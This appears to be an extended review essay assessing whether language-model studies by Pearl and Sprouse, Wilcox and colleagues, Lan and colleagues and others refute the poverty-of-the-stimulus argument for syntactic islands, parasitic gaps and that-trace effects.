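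This is a serious problem for surprisal as a complete theory of reading difficulty, but it does not affect the tests of fillers and gaps, which use surprisal to measure what a model expects and assume nothing about reading times. A model can underestimate how long people pause at "tripped" and still have learned which sentences may contain a gap. Everyday text hardly ever contains a parasitic gap, so a model whose surprisals matched human reading times on such text could still have learned nothing about parasitic gaps.

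## The case that language models undermine the argument

Empiricists who use language models against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument look for a counterexample to premise 4, the claim that no domain-general learning method favours the right generalisations. Islands are a good target because nativists have relied on them heavily. In 2005 Chomsky listed five proposals from 1955 to 1977 that he considered the most successful attempts to describe innate grammar. Wilcox and colleagues point out that linguists used four of them to explain where fillers and gaps can occur.

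Some empiricists claim much more. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that models such as GPT-3 are serious theories of human linguistic cognition, and better than any from Chomsky's school. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this in a reply, but he counts the work of Wilcox, Futrell and Levy among the studies that have fruitfully examined language models with the tools of cognitive science. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy's argument needs a model only as an example of what a general learner can acquire, and a model can be that even if it is a poor theory of the human mind.

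### A learner that counts paths to the gap

In 2013, Pearl and Sprouse's *Syntactic islands and learning biases* described the first serious candidate, a program that acquires four kinds of island by counting. It is not a neural network, and its input sentences must already be parsed into nested phrases, with the gap marked. For each sentence it lists the phrases that contain the gap but not the filler, from the largest to the smallest.

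In "What do you think she saw ___?", the gap is in the verb phrase "saw ___", which is in the clause "she saw ___", which is in the verb phrase beginning with "think", which is in the main clause. Linguists also assume a layer around the embedded clause for an introducing word such as "that" or "whether". In this sentence the layer is empty. With IP for a clause, VP for a verb phrase and CP for the introducing layer, the path to the gap is:

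start – IP – VP – CP(empty) – IP – VP – end

The program splits the path into overlapping sequences of three, called trigrams. The first is start–IP–VP, the next is IP–VP–CP(empty), and so on. It adds one to its count for each. The score of a new sentence is the product of the probabilities of the trigrams in its path, where:

P(trigram) = (times observed + 0.5) / (all trigrams observed + 0.5 × number of different trigrams)

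The 0.5 gives a small probability to trigrams that the program has never met.

Pearl and Sprouse counted how often each path occurred in 101,838 utterances addressed to children, which contained 20,923 dependencies between a word like "what" and its gap. They estimated that a child hears about 200,000 such dependencies in three years, and drew that many paths at random for training. Almost 90 percent had the gap in the simplest places, the object or the subject of the main clause.

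After training, the path in "What does Meredith think that Leo plays?" had a log probability of −13.84, and the path in the ungrammatical "What does Meredith wonder whether Leo plays?" had −18.54, a difference of 4.70. The logarithms are base 10, so the ungrammatical path is about 50,000 times less probable. The difference was the same for adjunct islands with "if", somewhat larger for complex noun phrases, and 12.28 for subject islands. Pearl and Sprouse describe the last figure as "12.28 times less acceptable", but it means the ungrammatical path is nearly two trillion times less probable.

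The method works because each of these violations contains at least one trigram that never occurred in the input. The learner doesn't need to be given a rule against gaps in "whether" clauses. It learns which routes lead to gaps and gives a low score to any route with an unfamiliar trigram. Long sentences can still score well if every trigram is familiar. "What does Lily think Jack heard she stole?" scores −13.67, far above the island violations, although its route is longer than theirs.

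Pearl and Sprouse acknowledge that their learner depends on several design choices. A version that counted single phrases would miss complex noun phrase and subject islands, and one that counted pairs would miss subject islands. The learner also has to sort embedded clauses by their introducing word, because otherwise it could not distinguish a "whether" clause from a "that" clause. Pearl and Sprouse say they don't know how a child would come to track these particular things, and they acknowledge that the learner wrongly rejects parasitic gaps.

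The usual objection is that the learner is assumed to have a parser already. Wilcox and colleagues say the study shows that a learner who can already parse can learn islands, which shifts the dispute to whether a general learner can acquire parsing. Pearl and Sprouse reply that almost every fact of syntax depends on phrase structure, so an innate bias towards phrase structure would not be specific to islands. This is a fair defence of their account of islands, but it does not refute premise 4, because such a bias could itself be specific to language.

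In 2024, Gulrajani and Lidz raised a more damaging version of the objection in *Reassessing a model of syntactic island acquisition*. The parses in the training data are those of an adult, who already knows about islands. For example, an adult understands "why" in "Why does Meredith wonder whether Leo plays piano?" as asking about the wondering. A child who did not yet know that "whether" clauses are islands could take it as asking why Leo plays, and would then record a path through the island.

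Gulrajani and Lidz added misparsed sentences of this kind to the input. For "whether" and "if" clauses alike, five were enough to give the violations a higher score than the grammatical comparison. A few sentences can easily change the result because the grammatical comparison uses "that", and a path with "that" appears only twice in the whole corpus. But the speech to children did contain 69 sentences with adjunct clauses that a child could misparse, such as "How can he sit comfortably if you take all the pillows off?" When Gulrajani and Lidz let the learner choose at random between the two parses of each such sentence, the island effect for "if" disappeared. Real children probably don't choose at random, because they can usually tell from the situation what somebody is asking, and Gulrajani and Lidz describe their assumption as a kind of worst case.

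They also question what the scores measure. "What was she hoping to see?" and "What was she happy to see?" are both fine, yet their scores differ by 14.77, which is more than the difference for any of the four islands. Pearl and Sprouse had suggested distinguishing rare paths from impossible ones by penalising unseen trigrams more heavily. That works only if the learner never records a path through an island by mistake.

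### Learning from unparsed text

Neural language models avoid the objection about parsing because they are trained only on sequences of words. However, it was in doubt from the beginning whether they learn islands. In 2018, Chowdhury and Zamparelli concluded from the low probability their recurrent network gave some yes/no questions that it was responding to accumulated complexity and not to islands. In their 2019 follow-up on relative clauses, the network again seemed to respond to islands, but it responded in much the same way to control sentences without islands.

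Their hypothesis is still plausible, even though whole-sentence probabilities are a weak measure. If complex structure makes a network lose information about earlier words, it will lose information about the filler too, and the wh-effect will shrink inside an island whether or not the network has learned anything about islands. To support the claim that networks learn islands, researchers have to show that networks retain information about fillers through other kinds of complex structure and retain other information through islands.

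Wilcox and colleagues set out to show both. They had begun testing recurrent networks on fillers and gaps in 2018, and their later study added transformers and more sentences. Their 5-gram baseline was trained on the British National Corpus. One LSTM, known in the literature as GRNN, was trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, and a much larger one, JRNN, was trained on a standard collection of newswire text. The other two models were GPT-2 and GPT-3. By the usual conversion, GRNN's training data amounts to about eight years of human language exposure and JRNN's to about eighty.

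### Fillers, hierarchy and distance

The basic test used 63 sets of sentences with gaps in three positions, for example:

- Subject: "I know who without thinking ___ showed the slides to the guests after lunch."
- Object: "I know what without thinking the businessman showed ___ to the guests after lunch."
- After a preposition: "I know who without thinking the businessman showed the slides to ___ after lunch."

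All four neural models had learned that fillers and gaps go together in every position, but the 5-gram model had not. The wh-effect at a subject gap was about 4 bits in size for the newswire LSTM, so a filler made the gap roughly sixteen times as likely.

To test whether the models were only reproducing the frequencies in their training text, Wilcox and colleagues counted gaps in a parsed corpus of the *Wall Street Journal* and found 21,041 in subject position, 11,657 in object position and 5,179 after prepositions. GPT-2 and both LSTMs nonetheless had their strongest wh-effects for objects, while GPT-3's pattern was closer to the corpus frequencies. Wilcox and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the models had generalised, but the evidence is weak because there is no obvious reason to expect the wh-effect to follow the raw frequency of gaps.

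A model could pass this test with a crude rule: after a filler, expect a gap wherever a noun phrase might go. English is stricter, because a filler can only link to a gap in its own part of the sentence. This pair has the same structure as the test sentences:

- Grammatical: "The fact that the editor knows who the lawyer shocked ___ in court shocked the public last week."
- Ungrammatical: "The fact that the editor knows who the lawyer shocked the judge in court shocked ___ last week."

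In the ungrammatical sentence, the gap is in the main clause, outside the clause that "who" introduces. Across 45 sets, the wh-effect was significantly smaller in the main clause for all four neural models. However, GPT-3's reduction came mostly from sentences without a gap, and Wilcox and colleagues say its behaviour at gaps is inconsistent with having learned the restriction. The Wikipedia LSTM still had an effect at gaps in the main clause, but in the wrong direction.

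The main-clause gap is also further from the filler, so distance might explain the result. The next test lengthened the dependency without breaking any grammatical rule, by embedding clauses inside clauses. The longest sentences had five layers, as in "I know who the cook said the maid thought the butler heard the driver believed the duchess insulted ___ at dinner." Such sentences are very rare. In a parsed corpus of about 100,000 sentences from recordings of children and their families, Wilcox and colleagues found 44 with three layers of embedding and 9 with four.

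Judging by the combined effect of filler and gap, every neural model linked the filler to its gap at every depth from two to five layers. The link weakened after one extra layer in the two GPT models, two in the Wikipedia LSTM and three in the newswire LSTM. Measured only at gaps, the wh-effect was no longer distinguishable from zero for GPT-2 at five layers and for GPT-3 at four and five. When Wilcox and colleagues analysed the two experiments together, a main-clause gap reduced the effect more than extra embedding did in every neural model except GPT-3. This is good evidence, especially for the LSTMs, against the idea that any complicated material makes the network forget the filler.

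### Seven islands and the pronoun control

To check that islands do not block all information, Wilcox and colleagues added to their island tests some sentences in which a noun creates an expectation about a pronoun:

- "The actress thinks they insulted his/her performance."
- "The actress got mad after they insulted his/her performance."

After "actress", a model should assign lower surprisal to "her" than to "his". English pronouns can refer back to a noun from inside an island, so this difference should be just as large when the pronoun is in an adjunct clause, which is an island. If the network loses earlier information in complicated structures, the difference should shrink along with the wh-effect.

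Wilcox and colleagues report that the gender expectation did not weaken in adjunct, complex noun phrase, coordination, sentential subject or wh-islands, while the wh-effect fell in most of the same structures. Left-branch islands have no gender control because their filler is a phrase like "how expensive" and no pronoun sentence matches it. The comparison is the most direct answer to Chowdhury and Zamparelli, whose complexity hypothesis predicts that both expectations should weaken. It does not rule out that the network is bad at tracking fillers specifically, but the embedding test provides evidence against that.

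In their manuscript of November 2021, Wilcox and colleagues report 28 island tests, one for each of the four neural models on each of the seven islands. In 24 of them the island significantly reduced the link between filler and gap. They estimate the extra surprisal due to the island at between 2.6 and 9.3 bits in the significant tests, with the largest effects for coordination. In the other four tests the estimates were 1.3, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2 bits, in the expected direction but too uncertain to count. Those four were:

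- GPT-2 on left-branch islands
- GPT-2 on sentential subject islands
- the Wikipedia LSTM on sentential subject islands
- the Wikipedia LSTM on subject islands

In their February 2022 revision, Wilcox and colleagues count eight tests per model and find 28 of 32 significant. According to their summary, GPT-2 succeeds on every island and GPT-3 accounts for two of the failures. This contradicts their account of the individual tests, in which GPT-2 still fails on the two islands listed above.

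In the revision, Wilcox and colleagues also apply a stricter standard, under which the wh-effect inside an island should be zero, not just smaller than elsewhere. A model passed a check if the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect included zero or if the effect reversed. They tested sentences with and without gaps separately, for a total of 64 checks. The models passed 42, or about 65 percent, compared with 88 percent under the first standard. The newswire LSTM passed 12 of its 16 checks, the Wikipedia LSTM 11, GPT-2 10 and GPT-3 9.

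The next table compares the two standards, using only the sentences with gaps for the stricter one.

| Island | Significant reduction of the wh-effect | No detectable wh-effect at the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adjunct | All four models | Both LSTMs, GPT-2 |
| Complex noun phrase | All four | Newswire LSTM; GPT-2 with "which" but not "that" |
| Coordination (second half) | All four | All four |
| Left branch | Both LSTMs, GPT-3 | All four |
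| Sentential subject | Newswire LSTM, GPT-3 | None |
| Subject | Newswire LSTM, GPT-2, GPT-3 | Wikipedia LSTM |
| Wh-island | All four | All four |

### From the results to the premise

Wilcox and colleagues think the models learn islands because doing so improves their predictions. The probabilities a model assigns to the possible next words must add up to one, so assigning probability to a gap inside an adjunct clause leaves less for the words that actually occur there. Suppose a model has processed "what" and predicts a gap after the verb in a later "after" clause. The training text almost always has an object in that position, and each time it does, training lowers the probability the model gives to a gap in similar positions. The absence of gaps is therefore evidence for a learner that makes predictions that can fail, and nobody has to mark a sentence as ungrammatical. This is an answer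 to the problem that Pullum and Scholz call stimulus absence.

Alternatively, something in the design of the networks may favour island constraints from the start. Wilcox and colleagues consider this unlikely because the designs differ so much. Some are LSTMs and others are transformers, and their inputs also differ: the Wikipedia LSTM takes in whole words, the newswire LSTM builds words from their letters, and the GPT models use pieces of words. All of them are trained to predict text, so their similar results suggest that this task is responsible. But the results could also come from a bias that all these designs share.

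The argument against premise 4 is that the models are domain-general learners and they acquire the link between fillers and gaps and many of the islands, so some domain-general learners favour the right generalisation. Wilcox and colleagues quote Lappin and Shieber's (2007) principle that if a learner acquires something, whatever bias it has is sufficient for acquiring it. If that bias is weak, this undermines the argument that learning requires a strong one.

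Wilcox and colleagues scaled back their conclusion between versions. In 2021 they called the results a strong refutation of the argument as applied to islands. The 2022 version drops "strong" and limits the refutation to the structures the models learned, noting weaker results for left-branch, subject and sentential subject islands. The abstract published in *Linguistic Inquiry* claims "empirical evidence against" the argument for this part of grammar. The dispute has continued, and Kobzeva, Arehalli and colleagues (2025) cite Lan and colleagues among the researchers who reject the conclusion.

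Wilcox and colleagues present their results as a reply to one argument for nativism, not as an argument that nativism is false. A child might still have an innate island constraint and never use the evidence that a network uses.

### How much of the premise falls

Premise 4 is universal, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. The newswire LSTM significantly reduced the wh-effect in all seven islands, but it was trained on a lifetime's worth of text. The Wikipedia LSTM was trained on an amount closer to what a child receives, and it failed on two of the seven. If the argument is about learning from a childhood's worth of language, the counterexample covers only five islands.

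Wilcox and colleagues say that the amount of data makes little difference, because their smallest neural model, the Wikipedia LSTM, did as well as GPT-3. On the stricter standard the LSTM did slightly better, passing 11 checks to GPT-3's 9. But in the individual tests on the weaker standard, GPT-3 succeeded on all seven islands and the LSTM on only five. The claim therefore holds only on the stricter standard, and a nativist would ask about the two islands where the LSTM failed on the weaker one.

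Both of those islands involve subjects. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that differences between subjects and objects may be especially hard to learn from data, which is roughly what a nativist would expect if children had innate help with them. They also offer a less interesting explanation for sentential subjects. Their test sentences used clauses like "for the seniors to defeat" instead of the "that" clauses linguists usually use, because with "that", the matching sentences without a filler would have contained the word twice in a row. People may find violations with "for" more acceptable, in which case the models had less to learn.

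The Wikipedia LSTM's failure on ordinary subject islands doesn't show that it learned the wrong rule. It had no detectable wh-effect for gaps inside subjects, which is the correct result, and it was the only model to pass the stricter standard on these sentences. It failed the weaker standard because its wh-effect was also small in the comparison sentences without an island, such as "I know what ___ fetched a high price", so there was little for the island to reduce. The test therefore gives no good evidence that the model learned the island constraint either.

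There is also some doubt about the human side of the comparison. Chaves and Dery (2019), in *Frequency effects in Subject Islands*, provide evidence that the effect of subject islands on people vanishes when gaps inside subjects are as frequent and as natural in context as gaps in comparable sentences without an island. They attribute the effect to expectations, since the subject of a sentence is seldom the part being asked about. If they are right, subject islands are a poor example of innate grammar, and a learner that tracked how often gaps occur in subjects would have learned most of what there is to know about them. This would help the empiricist, but it would also remove one of the seven islands from the argument.

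The difference between a reduced effect and no effect matters for more of the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filler changes the surprisal of the word after a gap by −4 bits in an ordinary sentence and by −2 bits in an island. The reduction may be highly statistically significant, but the filler still makes that word four times as likely inside the island. It should make no difference for a speaker who treats the island as closed. A model like this has learned that gaps are less common in islands. That is useful knowledge, and it may be how a learner starts, but the rule in premise 3 is that the gap is not allowed there at all.

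Requiring an effect of exactly zero would be too strict, since people occasionally write sentences that violate islands and a good model of text should reflect this. A model can also meet the stricter standard because the measurement is imprecise, since a confidence interval can include zero even when there is an effect. The left-branch test, which every model passed at the gap, had only 20 sets of sentences, and GPT-2 passed it there without showing a significant reduction. The most convincing cases are therefore those in which a model shows a clear wh-effect outside the island, a significant reduction inside it, and no detectable effect at the gap inside it. Coordination and wh-islands meet these conditions for all four neural models, and adjunct islands meet them for three, including the Wikipedia LSTM. For these structures, it seems hard to maintain that no general learner could find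 the pattern. No model met the stricter standard for sentential subjects, with or without a gap.

The tests also cover only some of the constructions to which island constraints apply. Wilcox and colleagues used only embedded questions of the type "I know what ...", because questions like "What did the lion eat?" add an extra "did". They acknowledge that a model might have learned the constraints for these sentences and not for relative clauses, but argue that even piecemeal success would show that the constraints are learnable in principle for one part of the grammar.

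### Islands in other languages

Even if premise 4 is false for English islands, nativists can still argue from the fact that similar islands appear in unrelated languages. Wilcox and colleagues expect this argument to become the more important one. A model trained on English can show that English text contains enough information about English islands, but it cannot explain why speakers of other languages have such similar restrictions.

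The similarity is only partial. According to Wilcox and colleagues' survey of earlier work, Russian, Polish and Czech allow left-branch gaps, Japanese and Korean allow gaps in adjuncts, and Swedish, Danish and Norwegian allow them in complex noun phrases. Only the ban on a gap in one half of a coordination seems to hold everywhere. This variation means that children have to learn at least some of the list from what they hear. It is compatible with both an innate set of options and explanations based on how people use and process sentences.

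Pearl and Sprouse's learner acquires whatever pattern its input contains, so it predicts no limits on how islands can vary from one language to another. The linguist Luigi Rizzi reported in 1982 that Italian has complex noun phrase islands but neither wh-islands nor subject islands, and Esther Torrego reported in 1984 that wh-islands and subject islands pattern together in Spanish too. If the two kinds of island are correlated across languages, Pearl and Sprouse would have to call it a coincidence. They doubt that the correlation is so firm, because experiments on English relative clauses found subject islands without wh-islands, and they think only studies of more languages can settle the question.

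## The case that the models' failures support the argument

English speakers who know that subjects are islands also accept a parasitic gap inside a subject when there is a second gap outside the subject. Lan and colleagues treat this as part of knowing islands. A learner that concluded that subjects never contain gaps would be right about nearly every sentence it met, but it would not have learned the English rule, which includes this exception. On this view, a language model undermines the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for fillers and gaps only if it also learns when a second gap makes the first acceptable.

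In coordination, the exception is closely tied to the rule, because if one half contains a gap, the other half must contain one too. Wilcox and colleagues tested sentences with a gap only in the second half, and all four neural models had learned not to expect one there. Lan and colleagues put a gap in the first half, so the second half needs one as well. A model that has learned only that gaps are rare after "and" would pass the first test and fail the second.

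### The models and the test sentences

Lan and colleagues tested seven models, trained on 8.6 million to 402 billion tokens of text. The two smallest, an LSTM and a transformer, learned from speech to 52 North American children between six months and twelve years old. Of all the training text, this is the most similar in kind to what children hear, but it contains far fewer words than they hear before they show knowledge of these constructions. Another LSTM and another transformer learned from Wikipedia, the corpus closest in size to a child's input. Lan and colleagues trained the Wikipedia transformer themselves to see what a newer design than the LSTM could learn from a corpus of that size.

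The other three models were GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J. OpenAI had fine-tuned this version of GPT-3, text-davinci-003, so its scores may not come from predicting ordinary text alone. The newswire LSTM was left out because it was too slow to run on thousands of sentences, although it had the best record of Wilcox and colleagues' models on their stricter island standard.

All seven models handled the simplest cases. After "I know who you talked with", each assigned lower surprisal to "yesterday" than to "Mary". Each also correctly assigned high surprisal to the gap before "jumped" in "I know who the question whether ___ jumped surprised Mary yesterday". In the next two sentence pairs, the parasitic gap and across-the-board movement examples with "annoy soon" and "annoy you soon", all seven assigned lower surprisal to the ungrammatical version.

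Two pairs could be an accident of vocabulary, so Lan and colleagues wrote small grammars that generate sentences from templates. These produced 8,064 sets of four sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement. Some are close to the original pairs and others are more complicated, along these lines:

- Parasitic gap: "I know who John's failure to dance with ___ is going to disturb ___ soon."
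- Across-the-board movement: "I know who John asked Kim about ___ recently and is going to claim that Patricia will kiss ___ soon."

The large number of sets makes the evidence look broader than it is. The parasitic-gap template combines 28 subject phrases, four linking phrases such as "is going to", three verbs, three objects and two adverbs. That makes 2,016 combinations, and the rest come from varying the names. A consistent failure across the sets can't be caused by the word "annoy" alone, but it still concerns only one sentence pattern. *Exploring Gaps in the APS* (2025) contributes a newly generated set of sentences to the separate dispute over whether that pattern is a fair test.

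### The scores

GPT-3 did best by far on direct preference, giving the grammatical continuation the higher probability in 40.9 percent of the parasitic-gap sets and 71.6 percent of the across-the-board sets. The best scores among the other six models were 18.1 percent on parasitic gaps, by the Wikipedia LSTM, and 30.1 percent on across-the-board movement, by the transformer trained on speech to children.

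Guessing would score about 50 percent, so the models that scored far below this were consistently wrong. Either they had not learned about second gaps, or a strong expectation of an object after verbs like "annoy" outweighed what they had learned. The across-the-board scores suggest that this expectation matters, because the transformer trained on speech to children beat GPT-J, which had about 47,000 times as much training text. The smaller model probably had a weaker preference for common phrases like "hug you", since it is unlikely to have learned more about coordination.

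Lan and colleagues use difference-in-differences to remove this obstacle. Every model except the LSTM trained on speech to children scored higher on both constructions by this criterion. But they consider only GPT-3's and GPT-J's scores convincingly high. GPT-2 stayed below 80 percent, and the smaller models did much worse.

The Wikipedia transformer scored 56.7 percent on across-the-board movement, little better than guessing, and 14.4 percent on parasitic gaps. If the filler had no influence, small accidental differences should fall in either direction and leave the score near 50 percent. Instead, on parasitic gaps, the model's relative preference for the gap was lower with the filler in about six sets out of seven. A score so far below 50 percent suggests that something in the sentences biased the model toward the wrong answer, possibly the extra name, such as "Mary", in the sentences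 without a filler.

Under this criterion, scores generally rose with corpus size. Lan and colleagues infer that the networks can approximate the pattern more closely, but only with much more text than a child hears. They estimate that GPT-2's corpus amounts to 10 human lifetimes of language, GPT-3's to 141 and GPT-J's to 500. The networks trained on larger corpora were also larger, so the trend does not isolate the effect of corpus size.

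A larger training corpus makes a model's success weaker evidence against nativism and its failure stronger evidence for it. A nativist can dismiss a success after 141 lifetimes of language because no child gets that much. A failure after 10 lifetimes is more informative than one after 10 months because the model had a better chance to learn. This is why Lan and colleagues are comfortable testing models trained on unrealistically large amounts of text.

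### No refutation, and the further claim of support

Lan and colleagues draw two conclusions. The first, which is much easier to defend, is that language models do not refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for fillers and gaps. To refute it, someone would have to show that a general learner can acquire this part of grammar from a realistic corpus, and a model that prefers "annoy you soon" has not been shown to do so. This conclusion holds even if the networks fail only because they are bad at learning this kind of pattern.

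How much these failures weaken Wilcox and colleagues' argument depends on how finely we divide the grammar. Their 2022 revision claims a refutation only for the structures that the models learned. A failure on parasitic gaps inside subjects does not cancel a success on wh-islands. A nativist who says that no general learner could discover that "whether" clauses restrict gaps still has to explain that success. The coordination result is easier to challenge, because across-the-board movement is part of the same rule. The Wikipedia LSTM had learned not to expect a lone gap in the second half of a coordination, but its scores give little evidence that it had learned when a gap is required there.

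The second conclusion, that the failures support the argument, requires some reason to think that a better neutral learner would also have failed on the same text. Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, reached the conclusion more directly. He reported that four models all failed on Ross's coordination rule in a test he ran with Lan and Chemla in 2022. He also gave an example in which GPT-4 had to choose between two sentences about "the person that Mary met ___ yesterday". The grammatical one had a second gap, in "that John will talk to Ed about ___ tomorrow", and the ungrammatical one had "his new idea" in place of that gap.

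GPT-4 chose the ungrammatical sentence and praised it as clearer and more informative. Katzir inferred that a human-sized corpus presumably contains too few relevant examples for an unbiased learner to acquire the rule. Since children do acquire it, he concluded that they are suitably biased.

That inference assumes the point in dispute. A model may fail because the text lacks the evidence, or because the model can't use the evidence that is there. Lan and colleagues, including Katzir, acknowledge in their later article that the failures, taken alone, might be due entirely to the models' limitations.

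Lan and colleagues offer some general reasons to take the failures seriously. The same networks handle simple fillers and gaps, and approximate many other aspects of language well. Engineers have spent decades developing these network designs to capture patterns in language, so any relevant biases in the designs are more likely to help than to hurt. Although the models lack the tone of voice and social setting available to children, they see no reason why parasitic gaps should depend on such cues if a model can learn basic filler-gap dependencies from text alone.

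These reasons are sensible, but a design could suit most of English and still be bad at linking one filler to two gaps. Lan and colleagues changed the Wikipedia transformer's training text to find out whether the model had this weakness.

### Adding the missing sentences

They generated examples of the two constructions, added them to the Wikipedia corpus and trained the transformer again. For each construction there were 200 new sentences, half with a filler and gaps and half with neither. To make memorisation less useful, Lan and colleagues kept the new sentences simpler than the test sentences:

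| | Added to the training text | Used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gap | I know who John's friendship with ___ will annoy ___ soon. | I know who John's playing with ___ is going to annoy ___ eventually. |
| Across-the-board movement | I know who John helped ___ recently and married ___ today. | I know who John met ___ recently and is going to hug ___ soon. |

In every test sentence, the verb before the second gap follows a phrase such as "is going to" or "is likely to", and it is sometimes embedded in further clauses. None of the added sentences have this extra structure. To improve on the test, a model would therefore have to apply what it learned from the added sentences to longer ones.

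The additions were tiny compared with the corpus. Wikipedia sentences average about 27 tokens, so 90 million tokens come to roughly 3.3 million sentences. The 100 examples of each construction made up about one sentence in 33,000. The scores nonetheless rose on every measure:

| | Direct preference before | Direct preference after | Difference-in-differences before | Difference-in-differences after |
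|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps | 1.3% | 5.3% | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Across-the-board movement | 13.7% | 35.8% | 56.7% | 97.2% |

The 97.2 percent for across-the-board movement is higher than other architectures achieved with much larger corpora. The result for parasitic gaps is less impressive, because although the filler now usually shifted the model's probabilities in the right direction, the model still gave the ungrammatical continuation the higher probability in about 19 sets out of 20. Lan and colleagues agree that this does not make them confident that the model had acquired the construction. They wanted to know only whether it could improve.

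### A poor corpus or a weak learner

More examples of the constructions improved the network's scores, which would not have happened if the network were incapable of approximating them. Its original failure must therefore be at least partly because the original corpus contained too little evidence. Lan and colleagues think it more likely than not that the input is too poor for any neutral learner, in which case children must have an innate bias that such a learner lacks.

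The extension is the weakest part of the argument, as Lan and colleagues recognise. Their result is consistent with the original corpus containing other useful evidence that this transformer could not use. Suppose Wikipedia contains enough sentences like "These are the reports that she filed ___ without reading ___", in which the second gap is inside an adjunct. A good learner might infer from them that a gap inside an island can be acceptable if the filler also has a gap outside it, and then apply this to subjects. A weaker learner might make no progress without examples of gaps inside subjects. Adding those examples would help the weaker learner, just as retraining helped the transformer, even though the original corpus was rich enough for the good learner.

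Lan and colleagues reply that the transformer generalised from simple examples to complicated ones, which makes it more plausible that it would have generalised from other relevant evidence too. This gives their argument a little support, but handling "is going to annoy" after seeing "will annoy" is a much smaller leap than getting from gaps in adjuncts to gaps in subjects. Adding only adjunct examples and then testing subjects would distinguish the two explanations more directly.

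Retraining also makes it more likely that a model passes the difference-in-differences test through a shortcut, by associating "who" with "soon" and "that" with "you". The added sentences could teach this association, since those with a filler include "I know who John's friendship with will annoy soon" and those without one would follow the pattern of "I know that John's friendship with Mary will annoy you soon". A model could learn from such pairs which endings go with which openings, without linking a filler to two gaps. The shortcut would also work in longer sentences, so the difference in structure between training and test does not rule it out. Testing the model on the same words in sentences where the second gap is not allowed could help show whether it had learned the shortcut or the link between a filler and two gaps.

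A network's results also depend on the random numbers it starts training with, and Lan and colleagues report the retrained model for a single random seed because each run took so long. The rise from 1.3 to 5.3 percent could easily be due to chance, though the rise from 56.7 to 97.2 percent is probably too large for that.

If the improvement is real, it may be unwelcome to nativists, because one example in 33,000 sentences was enough to change the model's behaviour considerably. At that rate, a child who hears 2.5 million utterances by the age of three, as in Pullum and Scholz's calculation, would hear about 75 examples. The supporting claim therefore depends on children hearing fewer useful examples than this, or learning far more from them than the transformer did. However, 75 natural examples might teach a network less than a hundred sentences from one template, because they would be more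 varied and harder to recognise.

For these reasons, any report of the result should call it tentative. Lan and colleagues describe their positive conclusion that way, and they do not claim to know why the network improved, because its workings are opaque. The abstract accompanying Tel Aviv University's *New article by Prof. Roni Katzir* (2026), a notice of the article's publication in *Linguistic Inquiry*, still says that the finding supports the argument "albeit tentatively".

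### The that-trace effect

Parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement both require a learner to accept an extra gap. The January 2026 version of the paper by Ziv and colleagues adds a case in which a learner has to reject an extra word. English speakers can usually include or omit "that" at the start of an embedded clause, but not if the subject of that clause is a gap:

| | Without "that" | With "that" |
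|---|---|---|
| Question about the object | Who did you say Sue loves ___? | Who did you say that Sue loves ___? |
| Question about the subject | Who did you say ___ loves Sue? | Ungrammatical: Who did you say that ___ loves Sue? |

Linguists call this the that-trace effect, because "trace" is another term for the gap that a displaced phrase leaves. German, Arabic, Wolof and Nupe have comparable effects, so it is not unique to English.

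The that-trace effect suits the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument because speakers almost never include "that" whether the gap is the subject or the object, although the sentence is grammatical when the gap is the object. The linguist Colin Phillips counted such sentences in 2013, and Ziv and colleagues draw on his figures. In the speech to children that Pearl and Sprouse analysed, only two dependencies crossed a clause with "that".

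A cautious learner that accepted only what it had heard often would reject "that" in both kinds of question. A bolder learner that had noticed "that" is optional in "I said that Sue loves him" would accept it in both. English-speaking children end up accepting it in one kind and rejecting it in the other, though the frequencies give them little reason to treat the two differently.

The similar frequencies also make the effect hard to test. A model may assign lower surprisal to "Who did you say loves Sue?" than to the version with "that" because people tend to omit "that" from questions, not because it has learned the that-trace effect. The same model would also assign higher surprisal to the grammatical "Who did you say that Sue loves?" than to the version without "that". A test of the that-trace effect should therefore check whether adding "that" raises surprisal more when the gap is the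 subject than when it is the object, following the same reasoning as the difference-in-differences test for fillers.

Ziv and colleagues tested eight models on parasitic gaps, across-the-board movement and that-trace effects. Only Meta's LLaMA 3.2 preferred the grammatical forms. If the models had failed only on parasitic gaps and across-the-board movement, the cause might have been a specific difficulty with linking one filler to two gaps. The that-trace result adds to the case because a that-trace violation has only one filler and one gap, so that explanation does not apply. However, Ziv and colleagues use the models as stand-ins for neutral learners, so their results need the same care as Lan and colleagues'. A failure shows that a model has not learned the pattern, but attributing that failure to the training text requires a further argument.

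### What larger models change

LLaMA 3.2 learned from far more text than any child hears, so its success does not show that a neutral learner could succeed with only as much language as a child hears. It does make it less plausible that the other models failed because transformers trained to predict text cannot learn to prefer the grammatical forms. The result fits the idea that smaller corpora contain too little evidence. It fits equally well with the idea that smaller corpora contain the evidence but only a better learner can use it, since newer models differ from older ones in size and design as well as in training text.

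Large models also do well when researchers ask them for ratings. In a small study of English and Norwegian, *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, Johnsen (2025) asked GPT-4 and a version of LLaMA 3 to rate 80 sets of sentences from 1 to 5, including some with the parasitic gap in an adjunct, as in "Which organization did you donate money to ___ because you believed in ___?", and others with it inside the subject, before the main gap. GPT-4's ratings were nearly perfect for English parasitic gaps. They matched the expected judgments on 83 percent of the English across-the-board items, but only 29 percent of the Norwegian ones.

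In Lan and colleagues' direct test, GPT-3 showed the opposite pattern, scoring much better on across-the-board movement than on parasitic gaps. The two results don't contradict each other, because GPT-4 is a different model and Johnsen used ratings, but the reversal is a reason to be careful about calling either construction harder. Johnsen's scoring key also wrongly lists "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" among the ungrammatical variants, though Johnsen later says that such sentences should generally count as well formed.

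Johnsen takes the results as support for the view that grammar can emerge from exposure to language without an innate system. As evidence about children, they have the same limitation as LLaMA 3.2's success, because they show what models can do after training on an enormous amount of text and, in this case, additional training to follow instructions. They are better evidence against the claim that predicting words can never lead to sensitivity to parasitic gaps.

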